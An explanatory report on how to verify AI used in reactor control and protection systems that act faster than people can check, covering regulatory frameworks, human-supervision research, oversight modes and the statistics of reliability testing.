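# Verifying AI control and protection systems that act faster than people can check

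## Control systems, protection systems and the time available to check them

Nuclear reactors, aircraft and power grids depend on automatic equipment because their condition can change faster than a person can notice, decide and act. Engineers divide this equipment into two kinds. A control system continuously adjusts a plant or vehicle to keep it in its normal working range. A protection system is separate equipment that stays idle until the plant crosses a limit, then forces it into a safe state, for example by shutting down a reactor. Traditionally, both kinds follow rules that an engineer wrote out in full. Developers now propose to use artificial intelligence in both, meaning software that learns its behaviour by training on data. Usually this is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose many adjustable numbers (weights) are set during training.

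A person can read an AI-written maintenance plan before anyone acts on it, but nobody can review a command that moves a valve within a second of leaving the computer. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) described a class of AI uses with this difficulty, and gave AI-optimised control and protection algorithms as an example. They wrote that such a system can be safe only if the AI functions properly or sturdier equipment deals with its failures. Either option needs evidence that doesn't depend on a person checking each command.

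### One reactor, two systems

Pressurised-water reactors designed by the American company Westinghouse illustrate the different roles of control and protection systems. Water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators, and the steam turns a turbine. Control rods absorb neutrons, so pushing them into the core slows the chain reaction and pulling them out speeds it up.

The NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a training text, describes the rod controller. The controller uses a steam pressure in the turbine, which tracks the turbine's power output, to set a target temperature for the coolant. It compares this target with the measured average temperature. It withdraws the rods if the coolant is too cold and inserts them if it is too hot, moving them faster when the gap is larger. So when the grid draws more power, the turbine takes more steam, the target temperature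 rises, and the rods withdraw until the coolant reaches the new target. The controller moves only one group of rods, the control banks. The shutdown banks stay fully withdrawn until needed.

The protection system has a much simpler job. For each quantity that matters, separate sensors feed up to four channels, and each channel compares its reading with a fixed setpoint. In the NRC's example, the setpoint for coolant pressure is 2,385 pounds per square inch (about 164 bar). If one channel reads above that, its output drops to zero and nothing else happens. If a second channel also reads above the setpoint, the logic cuts the voltage that holds two circuit breakers closed. The breakers are in series on the power supply to the rod drives, so opening either one cuts power to the magnets holding the rods, and every rod falls into the core. This automatic shutdown is called a reactor trip.

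Because a trip requires two of the four channels, one faulty sensor cannot cause a spurious trip (a shutdown that the plant did not need), and one dead sensor cannot prevent a real one, since three others remain. Most of the design also fails in the safe direction, since losing electrical power releases the rods. Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse (W) Reactor Protection System (RPS)* lists a second coil on each breaker that opens the breaker when the coil gains power, so the breaker does not depend on one mechanism.

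The controller takes some of its readings from the protection channels, so the two systems are not fully separate. Isolation amplifiers pass these signals in one direction only, so a short circuit on the control side does not affect the protection side. However, the failure of a shared sensor can disable one protection channel and, at the same time, cause the controller to make a dangerous manoeuvre. The design therefore has to withstand another independent failure in addition to that one.

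A controller runs continuously, so its faults usually show up in normal operation, but a protection system may sit idle for years, and a fault in it can stay hidden until the system is needed. To find such faults, technicians test each channel while the reactor runs. They feed in an artificial signal and change it until a lamp goes out, which marks the point where the channel trips. From that point they learn nearly everything about the comparison the channel makes, because the rule contains only one number. Neural networks have no equivalent test, which causes much of the difficulty with using AI in these systems.

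### How much time there is

After a trip, the control rods are fully in the core within "a handful of seconds", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11*. Problems can develop almost as quickly. *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2010 event at Arkansas Nuclear One, an American plant. Someone began to switch rod control from automatic to manual but did not complete the switch, and reactor power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds. The table compares these times with the time technicians need to test the protection system's logic.

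| Event | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Rods fully inserted after a trip | A handful of seconds | Union of Concerned Scientists |
| Power rise after an incomplete handover of rod control | Some 40 seconds | Mascherona and colleagues |
| Test of the trip logic in one train, newer solid-state design | About 1 hour | NRC |
| Test of the trip logic in one train, older relay design | 4 hours | NRC |

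(A train is one of the two complete, independent sets of trip logic.)

Response times vary more widely across other machines. A relay guarding a power line must act in a small fraction of a second, and the controller of a fusion plasma must correct its magnets many times a second. Aircraft collision avoidance works in seconds. The level in a large tank may take minutes to drift out of range, which gives an operator time to check what the controller is doing and intervene.

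Ordinary reactor trips also happen without anyone approving them first, so speed alone is an old problem. The accepted solution is to use a rule simple enough for people to check in advance. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC point out that reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits and readily spot one that malfunctions. They cannot do this with many AI systems, because the user gets little information about how an output follows from the inputs.

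### The regulators' four regions

The three regulators sort uses of AI by how much a failure would matter for safety or security and by how much autonomy the AI has. Autonomy ranges from AI that informs or assists a person who decides to AI that makes the decisions itself while a person supervises or hardly intervenes.

The axes divide AI uses into four regions. Region one covers low-consequence uses in which a person decides, and region two covers low-consequence uses in which the AI acts. Region three covers high-consequence uses in which people can verify the output before anyone acts on it, such as help with designing or maintaining safety systems. Region four covers high-consequence uses in which people are less able to do this, including AI-optimised control and protection. In November 2026, the NRC was still presenting the 2024 paper as an outline of guiding principles.

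The time available to verify an output separates region three from region four. The regulators accept that people may be technically capable of verifying a region-four output, but say they may not manage it "within a reasonable time limit". The same algorithm can therefore belong to either region, depending on what it is connected to. A network is in region three if it proposes tomorrow's rod movements to an engineer, and in region four if it is connected to the rod drives, even though its accuracy is the same.

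An error that nobody notices in region three could do significant harm, so the regulators want a robust verification process. They also warn of common-cause failure (a single cause that defeats several components at once) if many reactors use the same AI. They do not define "reasonable". Adelard, a British safety consultancy, questions in its report for the ONR, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), whether operators will have the time, experience and knowledge to catch wrong information, since owners may buy AI to raise throughput or employ less skilled staff. A plant that gives its engineers one minute to check each recommendation in effect moves a region-three system towards region four.

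The regulators also separate automation from autonomy. Automation performs a specific task according to rules set in advance. Their example is the reactor protection system, which acts when a measurement passes a defined limit. Autonomy is the ability to respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. This distinction explains why a very fast system with no human in it can still be well understood.

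It does not sort every case, though. A trained network that sets the opening of one valve resembles automation, because its response to any input was fixed before it went into service, but no person wrote the rule or foresaw all of its consequences. In *AI and Operational Boundaries* (2026), a paper from the Halden research project in Norway, Andreas Bye argues that machine-learning algorithms of this sort can to some extent be treated as deterministic software, because the same input gives the same output. Adelard uses a finer scale: information, advice, limited control (such as a single actuator, or one parameter within set limits) and full autonomy. It recommends developing assurance methods for levels up to limited control before anyone attempts full autonomy. Most of the systems relevant here would fall under limited control.

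### Three things called "AI-optimised"

The regulators leave the phrase "AI-optimised" undefined, and it can cover three quite different arrangements. A standard industrial controller makes the contrast clear. It computes its command *u* from the error *e*, the gap between the target and the measurement:

*u* = *K*₁ × *e* + *K*₂ × (the sum of past errors) + *K*₃ × (the rate at which *e* is changing)

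An engineer who picks the three constants has settled how the controller will behave.

**A fixed setting computed offline.** An AI program searches for good values of *K*₁, *K*₂ and *K*₃, or fills in a table of values for different power levels, and then takes no further part. Engineers can inspect everything that goes into service. They can read each number, and they can analyse and simulate the finished controller as they would one designed by hand. Adelard argues that a high failure rate may be acceptable for AI-generated designs in general, as long as the evaluation reliably picks out a good one. Bad candidates therefore hardly matter here, but the result depends entirely on the evaluation. This arrangement belongs in region three, even though the resulting controller may act in milliseconds.

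When a trained network replaces the formula and its weights stay constant in service, engineers can inspect the training data and procedure, analyse the program code for possible crashes, and test the network on many inputs. They can also read every weight, but this helps little because no weight corresponds to a written requirement. In conventional software, an engineer can trace a requirement to the lines of code that implement it. Adelard argues that a trained network's specification is in effect its training data, which may not match what the designers intended.

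Tests are weaker evidence for an AI model than for the pressure channel, where one result just below the setpoint and another just above it establish the behaviour everywhere else. Adelard describes the output of an AI model as often a "poorly behaved" function of its inputs, with odd results between points where it performs well, so two good test results are little evidence of how it behaves between them. Retraining the model to correct one error also changes its response to all inputs, so engineers have to repeat the tests they have already done.

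**A system that keeps learning in service** changes its weights as new data arrives. Engineers can inspect today's version, the learning rule and the data so far, but the version they inspected may be gone next week. To justify such a system, they would have to show that every change it could make to itself is safe. Adelard considers this infeasible in most cases and would allow continuous learning only where the plant can tolerate anything the AI might learn to do. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn that earlier checks of performance can quickly become obsolete.

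Claims about "AI control" often fail to distinguish between an offline search, a frozen network in live use, and a network that continues to learn. A result from an offline search is no evidence about a live network, and tests on a frozen network do not apply to one that continues to learn.

### Where the check can go

If nobody can check each output, people have to check the system that produces the outputs. Before operation, they can test the AI, prove mathematically that its outputs stay within bounds, or examine how the developers built it. During operation, a monitor can compare the AI's inputs or commands with fixed conditions and switch to a simpler system if those conditions aren't met. Alternatively, designers can rely on another safety layer, so that safety depends little on the AI.

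Both the regulators and Adelard lean towards the last of these. Adelard thinks it very unlikely that anyone could build enough confidence in the AI component itself, so the argument for safety has to be mainly about the wider system. The owner may show that the plant tolerates any output the AI could give, or that other equipment or people stop a bad output from doing harm. The owner may also argue that the AI removes larger risks than it adds.

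The first form may be the easiest for a simple output. If conventional equipment caps a valve at a safe flow, the flow stays safe whatever the AI requests. With several settings the work grows fast, because every combination has to be safe. Three settings with a hundred allowed values each give a million combinations, and six give a trillion. Adelard also points out that if every possible output is safe, a random number generator could safely replace the AI. The owner still has to show that the AI does something useful, and tighter limits leave it less room to do so.

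Bye gives the example of a machine-learning agent, presented at an NRC conference in 2024, that controlled the level of a tank in the chemical industry. The standard formula could not control the level, but the agent worked perfectly once trained. For a nuclear version, Bye would first limit the agent to a few inputs and outputs and test it for that use. Backup safety systems would deal with the consequences if it still failed, so the claim of safety would rest on those systems rather than on the AI.

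This reasoning does not transfer well to protection. The protection system is there to act when the controller fails, so if an AI protection system also fails, there may be little other protection left. Bye does not consider this part of the plant ready for AI methods, and notes that the nuclear industry has been sceptical even of ordinary digital equipment there. The regulators concede that in some applications conventional technology may be unable to prevent the consequences of an AI failure. The case for AI in control can already be argued from the equipment around it, but AI in protection would need much stronger evidence about the AI itself, unless a conventional trip remains alongside it.

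### Demands, failures and integrity levels

To compare kinds of evidence, engineers need a measure of how reliable a protection system is. A demand is an occasion when the plant needs the protection system to act, and the probability of failure on demand, *p*, is the chance that it fails to do so. If there are *d* demands per year, unprotected events occur at a rate of *d* × *p* per year. With one demand every ten years and a *p* of 1 in 1,000, that is one unprotected event every 10,000 years on average.

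The international standard IEC 61508, which the three regulators list as relevant, groups these probabilities into four safety integrity levels. The level depends on the probability of failure on demand for equipment that faces at most about one demand a year, and on the hourly rate of dangerous failures for equipment in frequent or continuous use, including a controller with a safety role.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
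|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The meaning of a failure rate depends heavily on whether it is measured per demand or per hour. Bye says nuclear process control requires failure rates of around one in a million, while AI engineers may be content with 94% correct answers, but does not specify the unit for the one in a million. One in a million per demand would be stricter than level 4, the highest level, while one in a million per hour is on the border between levels 1 and 2.

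For hardware that wears out, the calculation is fairly simple. If a part fails dangerously once in 100 years on average, and technicians test it every year and repair any faults, it will have been broken for half a year on average when they discover a fault. The chance that it is broken at any given moment is therefore about 0.01 × ½, or 1 in 200.

A trained network's wrong answers do not come from wear. When a frozen network gets an input wrong, it gives the same wrong answer every time it receives that input. Its probability of failure on demand is the chance that a demand is one of the inputs it gets wrong, so the probability depends on the operational profile, the range and relative frequency of situations that the system meets in service. If an ageing plant begins to produce different kinds of demand, the probability can rise without any change to the network. Calculating it requires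 knowing which inputs the network gets wrong and how often they occur. Adelard considers a systematic analysis of those inputs essentially impossible, and finds it more practical to treat the failures as random. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC said in 2024 that no method existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. They concluded that the integrity might have to come from the architecture around the AI.

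Even then the AI's behaviour matters, because it can affect *d* as well as *p*. The regulators give the example of an AI that analyses maintenance data for a nuclear plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often without cause, which trips the reactor and places more demands on the protection system. An AI controller that pushed the plant towards its limits once a year instead of once a decade would also multiply the rate of unprotected events by ten, even if the protection system worked as well as before.

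## How well people supervise machines that act in seconds

To stop a machine from doing harm, a supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose the problem, decide what to do and act. Supervision fails if the supervisor gets any of these steps wrong or finishes them too late to prevent the harm. Psychologists have timed the whole sequence most often in cars, where a driver may have only seconds to take over from the automation.

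### Taking over from a self-driving car

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. In most of the studies, the participant sat in a driving simulator while the car drove itself, and participants often did another task, such as reading. Then an alert went off or a hazard appeared, and the researchers timed how long the participant took to brake, steer or press a button. The studies reported 520 average times for different groups and conditions, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and had a mean of 2.72 seconds.

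Much of this variation came from how urgently the drivers had to act. In one experiment, people braked for a bright red stop sign after 0.87 seconds on average. In another, people who saw a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds, so a driver who takes over slowly may have been able to do it faster. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds. People also took over a full second faster on their second try, so the averages may be too low for real failures, which drivers usually face without practice.

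Averages also hide the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, list this among the limits of the meta-analysis. They add that participants knew they were in an experiment, and that it measured how quickly people took over, not how well. The *systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links shorter takeovers to harsher manoeuvres, less steady lane-keeping and a moderate rise in crashes. Zhang and colleagues cite one earlier review that considered anything under 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another that considered 10 seconds adequate.

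A controller that issues ten commands a second issues 27 in 2.72 seconds, so a person would be far too late to stop a particular one. A reactor's control rods would already be in the core before a distracted driver had taken over properly. The 40-second power rise at Arkansas Nuclear One was longer, but a reactor operator's job is harder than a driver's. A driver can see a stopped car ahead and only has to brake or steer, while an operator may have to work out what dozens of indications mean.

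### Watching for rare failures

Takeover experiments provide little evidence of how well people notice problems without being alerted, because 486 of the 520 conditions included an alert. If an AI controller makes a mistake that doesn't set off an alarm, a person has to spot it unprompted, perhaps after hours in which nothing went wrong.

Research on how well people monitor displays began in the Second World War, when British airborne radar observers missed more submarines the longer they watched their screens. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, describes how the psychologist N. H. Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory with a simulated radar display. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Many later experiments found the same pattern, often with at least half of the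 loss in the first 15 minutes.

Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but that urging people to pay attention had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces a long dispute about the cause. People may become worse at telling a signal from the background, become more reluctant to report a signal when they are unsure, or stop attending. The right remedy depends on the cause, since a clearer display will not help someone who has stopped looking at it.

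Automated driving produces a similar decline. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) had people supervise a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watch for hazards that the automation could not detect, which were vehicles stopped in unsafe positions at junctions. A summary of the work, *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), reports that the 22 young adults detected 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the start, reacted more slowly and found the task stressful. The effect was smaller in *Mind the road*, another simulator study. Responses to hazards showed no overall change with time, but they slowed slightly under partial automation and stayed stable when people drove manually.

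*Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to checking a machine's individual decisions. Twelve volunteers watched a simplified aircraft display for about 90 minutes. Whenever the autopilot made a significant change to the altitude, speed, heading or flaps, they judged whether the change followed a simple rule and pressed one of two keys. The changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart. People responded more slowly after longer waits, but the fitted slope implies a difference of only about a quarter of a second between the shortest wait and the longest. About 90% of their answers were correct, and accuracy did not decline during the session.

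This is good evidence that not all supervisors fail after half an hour. Older experiments with 6 to 36 sources to monitor also found little or no decline over several hours, although people missed many signals throughout. But the 90% covers only the changes that participants answered, and they gave no answer in about a tenth of the trials. If a supervisor's job is to stop bad commands, missing one is as harmful as approving it. Participants also had to intervene at least every minute or two, far more often than someone who supervises a reliable controller.

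### Relying on automation that is usually right

People also check less when the automation seems dependable. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 40 people took part in four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. For some people the routine's reliability stayed constant, and for others it switched between low and high every ten minutes. Those whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed.

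Expertise gives limited protection against complacency and automation bias. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency in both novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Both groups also showed automation bias, in which people follow an automated aid's wrong recommendation or fail to act because the aid did not prompt them. Training and instructions did not prevent this bias, which affected teams as well as individuals.

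More recent experiments with AI have had similar results. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 physicians worked with a diagnostic AI whose reliability declined over four blocks of cases. Afterwards, only 12.5% reported noticing the decline unprompted, and 37.5% did when asked directly about changes in the system. Half of the physicians assessed each case before seeing the AI's recommendation, but this did not help them notice the decline, which three people in each group reported unprompted. Trust in the AI fell slightly in both groups. Physicians who assessed cases first also lost confidence in their unaided judgements, although these had not got worse. They seem to have sensed a problem without identifying the AI as its source.

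These physicians did not have to act within seconds, so their difficulty was with diagnosis rather than speed. Adelard expects the same difficulty in nuclear plants, where operators may have to act as "intelligent supervisors" who recognise an AI's faults from their symptoms. It is uncertain how well laboratory results apply outside the laboratory. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments on people's reliance on AI, found that many used lay participants and crowd-workers, and that about a third simulated the AI instead of using a real one.

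Supervisors tend to over-rely on an AI controller that rarely makes errors, so they will probably catch a smaller share of its errors in operation than in tests where errors are common. Suppose a controller issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and a supervisor catches 90% of dangerous commands in such tests. Multiplying the two rates gives one uncaught command in 10,000 hours, which probably understates the risk because the supervisor's 90% is likely to fall when errors are so far apart. Improving the AI can therefore weaken the human check, and treating the two as independent layers of protection requires evidence from realistic conditions.

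### The 30-minute rule

Nuclear regulators have long allowed for the limits of human response. In Britain, ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) explains the relevant parts of its Safety Assessment Principles to inspectors. For fast-acting faults ("typically less than 30 minutes"), principle ESS.8 requires that "safety systems should be initiated automatically". Paragraph 405 adds that, once a safety system has begun to act, "no human intervention should be necessary for approximately 30 minutes".

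The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association also sets 30 minutes for existing reactors, but counts from the event that causes the problem, whereas ONR counts from when the plant indicates to the operator that protection is needed. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes for control-room actions and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere on the site as examples of the minimum delay that a safety analysis might assume.

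The rule rests on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they are under stress, face many alarms and do not yet fully understand the situation. The figure does not come from timing operators, and ONR explains that any such estimate would depend on the event, the plant and the support operators have. The rule also forces designers to make the automatic equipment large enough, for example by providing enough cooling water to last until someone can act.

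Suppose a fault means the plant needs extra cooling within 50 minutes, and an alarm alerts the operators after 1 minute. They might detect, diagnose and plan within 12 minutes of the alarm, but under the rule analysts cannot count on them to act until 30 minutes after it, at minute 31. If starting the pumps takes 5 minutes, analysts assume cooling from minute 36, which leaves a margin of 14 minutes. If the plant needed cooling within 20 minutes, the pumps would have to start automatically, even though the operators could probably start them by minute 18. And if the operators needed 40 minutes to diagnose the fault, analysts would have to use 40 minutes instead of 30.

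The rule has exceptions. An older plant may rely on earlier action by operators if its owner can show that automation is not reasonably practicable and that the operators have enough time. ONR also gives the example of a crane driver who is already in control, gets a clear alarm and only has to stop the crane. People in the driving experiments also respond to an obvious signal with a familiar action. Reactor operators rarely have such a simple task, which helps to explain the gap between 2.72 seconds and 30 minutes.

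The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that failures that happen within a few seconds, as in a pressurised-water reactor, need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She added that engineers should not build the plant if they cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge argues more broadly that a designer who considers operators unreliable automates whatever is easy to specify and leaves them the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks are usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and automation removes the practice that would prepare someone for either.

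One problem is that operators lose manual skills they do not use. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may control the process like a beginner, making it swing back and forth around the target instead of moving it smoothly to a new level with few actions. Operators also tend to be needed when the process is behaving abnormally, and taking over then requires more skill than usual.

Operators also lose their sense of the plant's current state. Bainbridge reports that operators who ran processes by hand might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this. An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by correcting for its effects until the controller can no longer compensate.

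Her strongest point for fast systems is that people are poorly placed to check the computer's decisions. If engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, using more variables and more precise criteria. A person therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the owner installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, that judgement is a poor standard for accepting or rejecting the computer's decisions.

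*Ironies of Automation* is mainly an argument supported by other people's studies, and some of its claims are too strong. Bainbridge wrote that nobody can watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour, but Ficarella and colleagues found stable accuracy over 90 minutes, though with more frequent events. Bainbridge's argument about speed does not depend on the half-hour limit, and it applies more strongly to a neural network because Bainbridge assumed a computer with written rules that an operator could at least learn.

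Her remedies have limits too. Operators could control the plant by hand briefly each shift, or practise on simulators, but nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Raising the failure rate artificially would keep people alert, but they would stop trusting the system. She concludes that the most successful automation, which seldom needs anyone to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training.

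### Whether explanations and better displays help

If people supervise AI badly because they cannot see what it is doing, better information should restore their control. There is good evidence that design affects how well people notice when they need to act. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues compared, drivers took control 1.41 seconds sooner with a sound or vibration than with a visual alert alone, although few studies tested this. But something has to trigger the alert. Bainbridge made a related point about displays of target values: if a computer can calculate what the values should be, it can also do the monitoring.

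The evidence for explanations is weaker. *Engaging with AI* (2025) measured how often people followed an AI's suggestions when it was right and when it was wrong, first with the suggestions alone and then with an added aid. People found written explanations helpful, but the explanations did not immediately change how much they relied on the AI. Showing the AI's confidence made people more likely to follow good suggestions and reject bad ones. A confidence score is also quicker to read than a written explanation, but it helps only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong.

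Even a perfect explanation takes time to read. Bainbridge argued that if operators have to follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use methods and a pace that they can follow, even if these are not the most efficient. A controller that acts several times a second would then have to give up the speed that was the reason for using it. Explanations may still help engineers who examine the controller before it goes into service or after an incident.

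### Approval, veto and audit

"Human oversight" can mean that a person approves each action, can veto an action before it takes effect, or audits actions afterwards. How quickly the person must act differs greatly among the three.

A machine that needs a person's approval for each action can act only as fast as the person decides. Someone who needed 2.72 seconds for each decision could approve at most 22 a minute, with no time to think about any of them. Approving each action is workable for a daily maintenance plan or a slow change in power. But when a controller adjusts a valve many times a second, a person can approve only the controller's limits.

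With a veto, the action goes ahead unless someone objects, so the person does less work but still needs time to notice, diagnose and decide. The machine has to announce each action and wait. That is practical for a tank whose level takes minutes to drift, but usually not for a protection system, because waiting uses up the margin the system exists to protect. ONR expects operators to be unable to cancel a correct safety-system action, but able to start one by hand and to step in if the system fails to work properly. An operator can check whether a pressure trip was correct by comparing the reading with the setpoint, but there may be no such simple comparison if a neural network ordered the trip.

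Operators of a fast controller can still switch the whole controller off. Doing so does not undo commands that have already taken effect, and it returns control of the plant to people who may be out of practice. The handover itself can also go wrong, as it did at Arkansas Nuclear One, where the switch to manual control was incomplete. Switching off is therefore most useful when a simpler automatic controller, rather than a person, can take over.

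People can audit a machine of any speed because they review its records after it has acted. They can also use methods that someone watching live cannot. The physicians who judged one case at a time mostly missed the AI's decline, but comparing hundreds of its recorded recommendations with confirmed diagnoses could reveal it. If a control system makes many small, recoverable errors, regular audits can lead to repairs before a serious failure. But an audit cannot undo the first serious error, and a protection system that acts once in ten years leaves very little to audit, so nearly all the evidence that it works has to be gathered before it goes into service.

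## How much testing it takes to show a low failure rate

The simplest way to gather evidence about a protection system before it enters service is to present it with many artificial demands and count the failures. If it never fails, its probability of failure on demand is probably low, and the more tests it passes, the lower the probability engineers can claim.

### Tests without a failure

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each demand, whatever happened on the others. It then handles one demand correctly with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* demands in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A poor system can pass a short test by luck, so engineers make the test long enough for such luck to be unlikely. For 95% confidence, its probability must be at most 5%:

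(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

To show that *p* is below 1 in 10,000, the system therefore has to handle about 30,000 demands without failing. If the test plan allows one failure, engineers add the chance of exactly one, *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, to the left-hand side, and the requirement rises to about 47,400 demands. They have to choose the plan in advance. If they meant to stop at 30,000 and carried on to 47,400 only because the system failed once, a system with a *p* of exactly 1 in 10,000 would have nearly an 8% chance of passing.

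The table applies the formula to the worst failure probability that each safety integrity level permits.

| Safety integrity level | Limit on *p* | Demands, no failures | Demands, one failure | Failure-free test at one demand a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 | Half an hour |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 5 hours |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 2 days |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 47,400 | 3 weeks |

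The 95% means that a system no better than the limit would fail such a test at least 95 times in 100. It is not the probability that this particular system meets the limit. That probability also depends on how plausible it was, before the test, that the system would meet it.

The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 uses the same formula with distance in place of demands, as *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains. Testers calculate the required test distance by dividing −ln α by the tolerable rate of hazardous behaviour, where α is the accepted chance of passing an unsafe vehicle. They must also argue that the test routes cover the relevant hazardous scenarios, including unidentified ones.

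Similar conditions apply whenever the formula is used. The test demands must match those in service in kind and frequency. The system must stay the same, testers must recognise every failure, and the outcomes must be independent. Suppose testers record 3,000 pressure surges and replay each in ten slightly different versions. If the system nearly always gets all ten right or all ten wrong, the 30,000 tests provide little more evidence than 3,000 would, which is enough to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlation between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

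### Why testing cannot reach the highest targets

Engineers count a controller's failures per hour, so the formula gives a test length in hours of about 3 divided by the failure rate. Showing that a controller meets even the lowest integrity level, which allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, takes 34 years of failure-free running on one machine. Showing a rate of one failure in a billion hours takes 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years.

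Two papers from 1993 explain why nobody can shorten the testing enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, one copy would run for 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for a first failure to 114 years, but testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive equipment.

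Engineers can't avoid impractically long tests by repairing each bug they find and extrapolating the improvement, because each remaining bug causes failures more rarely than the one before and so takes longer to find. Butler and Finelli tried this extrapolation with data from six programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs. Finding the last necessary bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

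Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.32 years. Protection systems have some of this advantage, because real demands are rare and a simulated one may be short. However, they add that slow systems usually need more computing time per input, and that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

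The other paper, Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with a Bayesian method, which treats *p* itself as uncertain. Suppose that before testing, an assessor considers every value of *p* from 0 to 1 equally likely. After *n* demands without failure, the chance that the next *m* also succeed is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1). This is about one half when *m* equals *n*, so after 30,000 successes in a row, there is still a roughly even chance of at least one failure in the next 30,000. To predict safe operation for much longer than the test lasted, the assessor needs other reasons to trust the system.

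### Adding what the assessor already believes

Bayesian methods let an assessor include such reasons, for example a good record with similar designs. The usual method needs a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible range of *p* before the test. Hardly anyone can justify a prior in that much detail, and when a test produces no failures, the result depends heavily on those details.

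Conservative Bayesian inference requires assessors to state only the prior beliefs they can defend. It considers every prior distribution consistent with those beliefs and uses the one that gives the least favourable result. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to self-driving cars. The researchers asked how many miles without a fatality would justify 95% confidence that a car was at least as safe as human drivers in the United States, who had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013.

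The answer depends on the assessor's confidence, before road testing, that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers:

| Method | Fatality-free miles |
|---|---|
| Classical formula, no prior belief | 275 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, 90% prior confidence | 69 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, 10% prior confidence | 476 million |

An assessor who starts with 90% confidence, or odds of 9 to 1, and wants to reach 95%, or 19 to 1, needs a test that improves the odds by a factor of about 2.1. This takes 69 million miles in the worst case, where a good car only just meets the goal and a bad car is only just worse than a human driver, so the two are hardest to tell apart. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence, or odds of 1 to 9, has to improve the odds by a factor of 171.

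The same arithmetic applies to a protection system. If an assessor is already 90% confident that *p* is below 1 in a million, about 7,500 failure-free demands, instead of 30,000, are enough to claim that *p* is below 1 in 10,000. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, about 52,000 are needed.

The reduction in testing is justified only if the 90% figure is. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that figure on simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning, which engineers can verify by ordinary methods. For an AI protection system with no such backup, the assessor would have much less evidence to support it. If the only prior belief is that *p* is probably below 1 in a million, no amount of failure-free testing can justify a claim of 1 in 10 million under this method.

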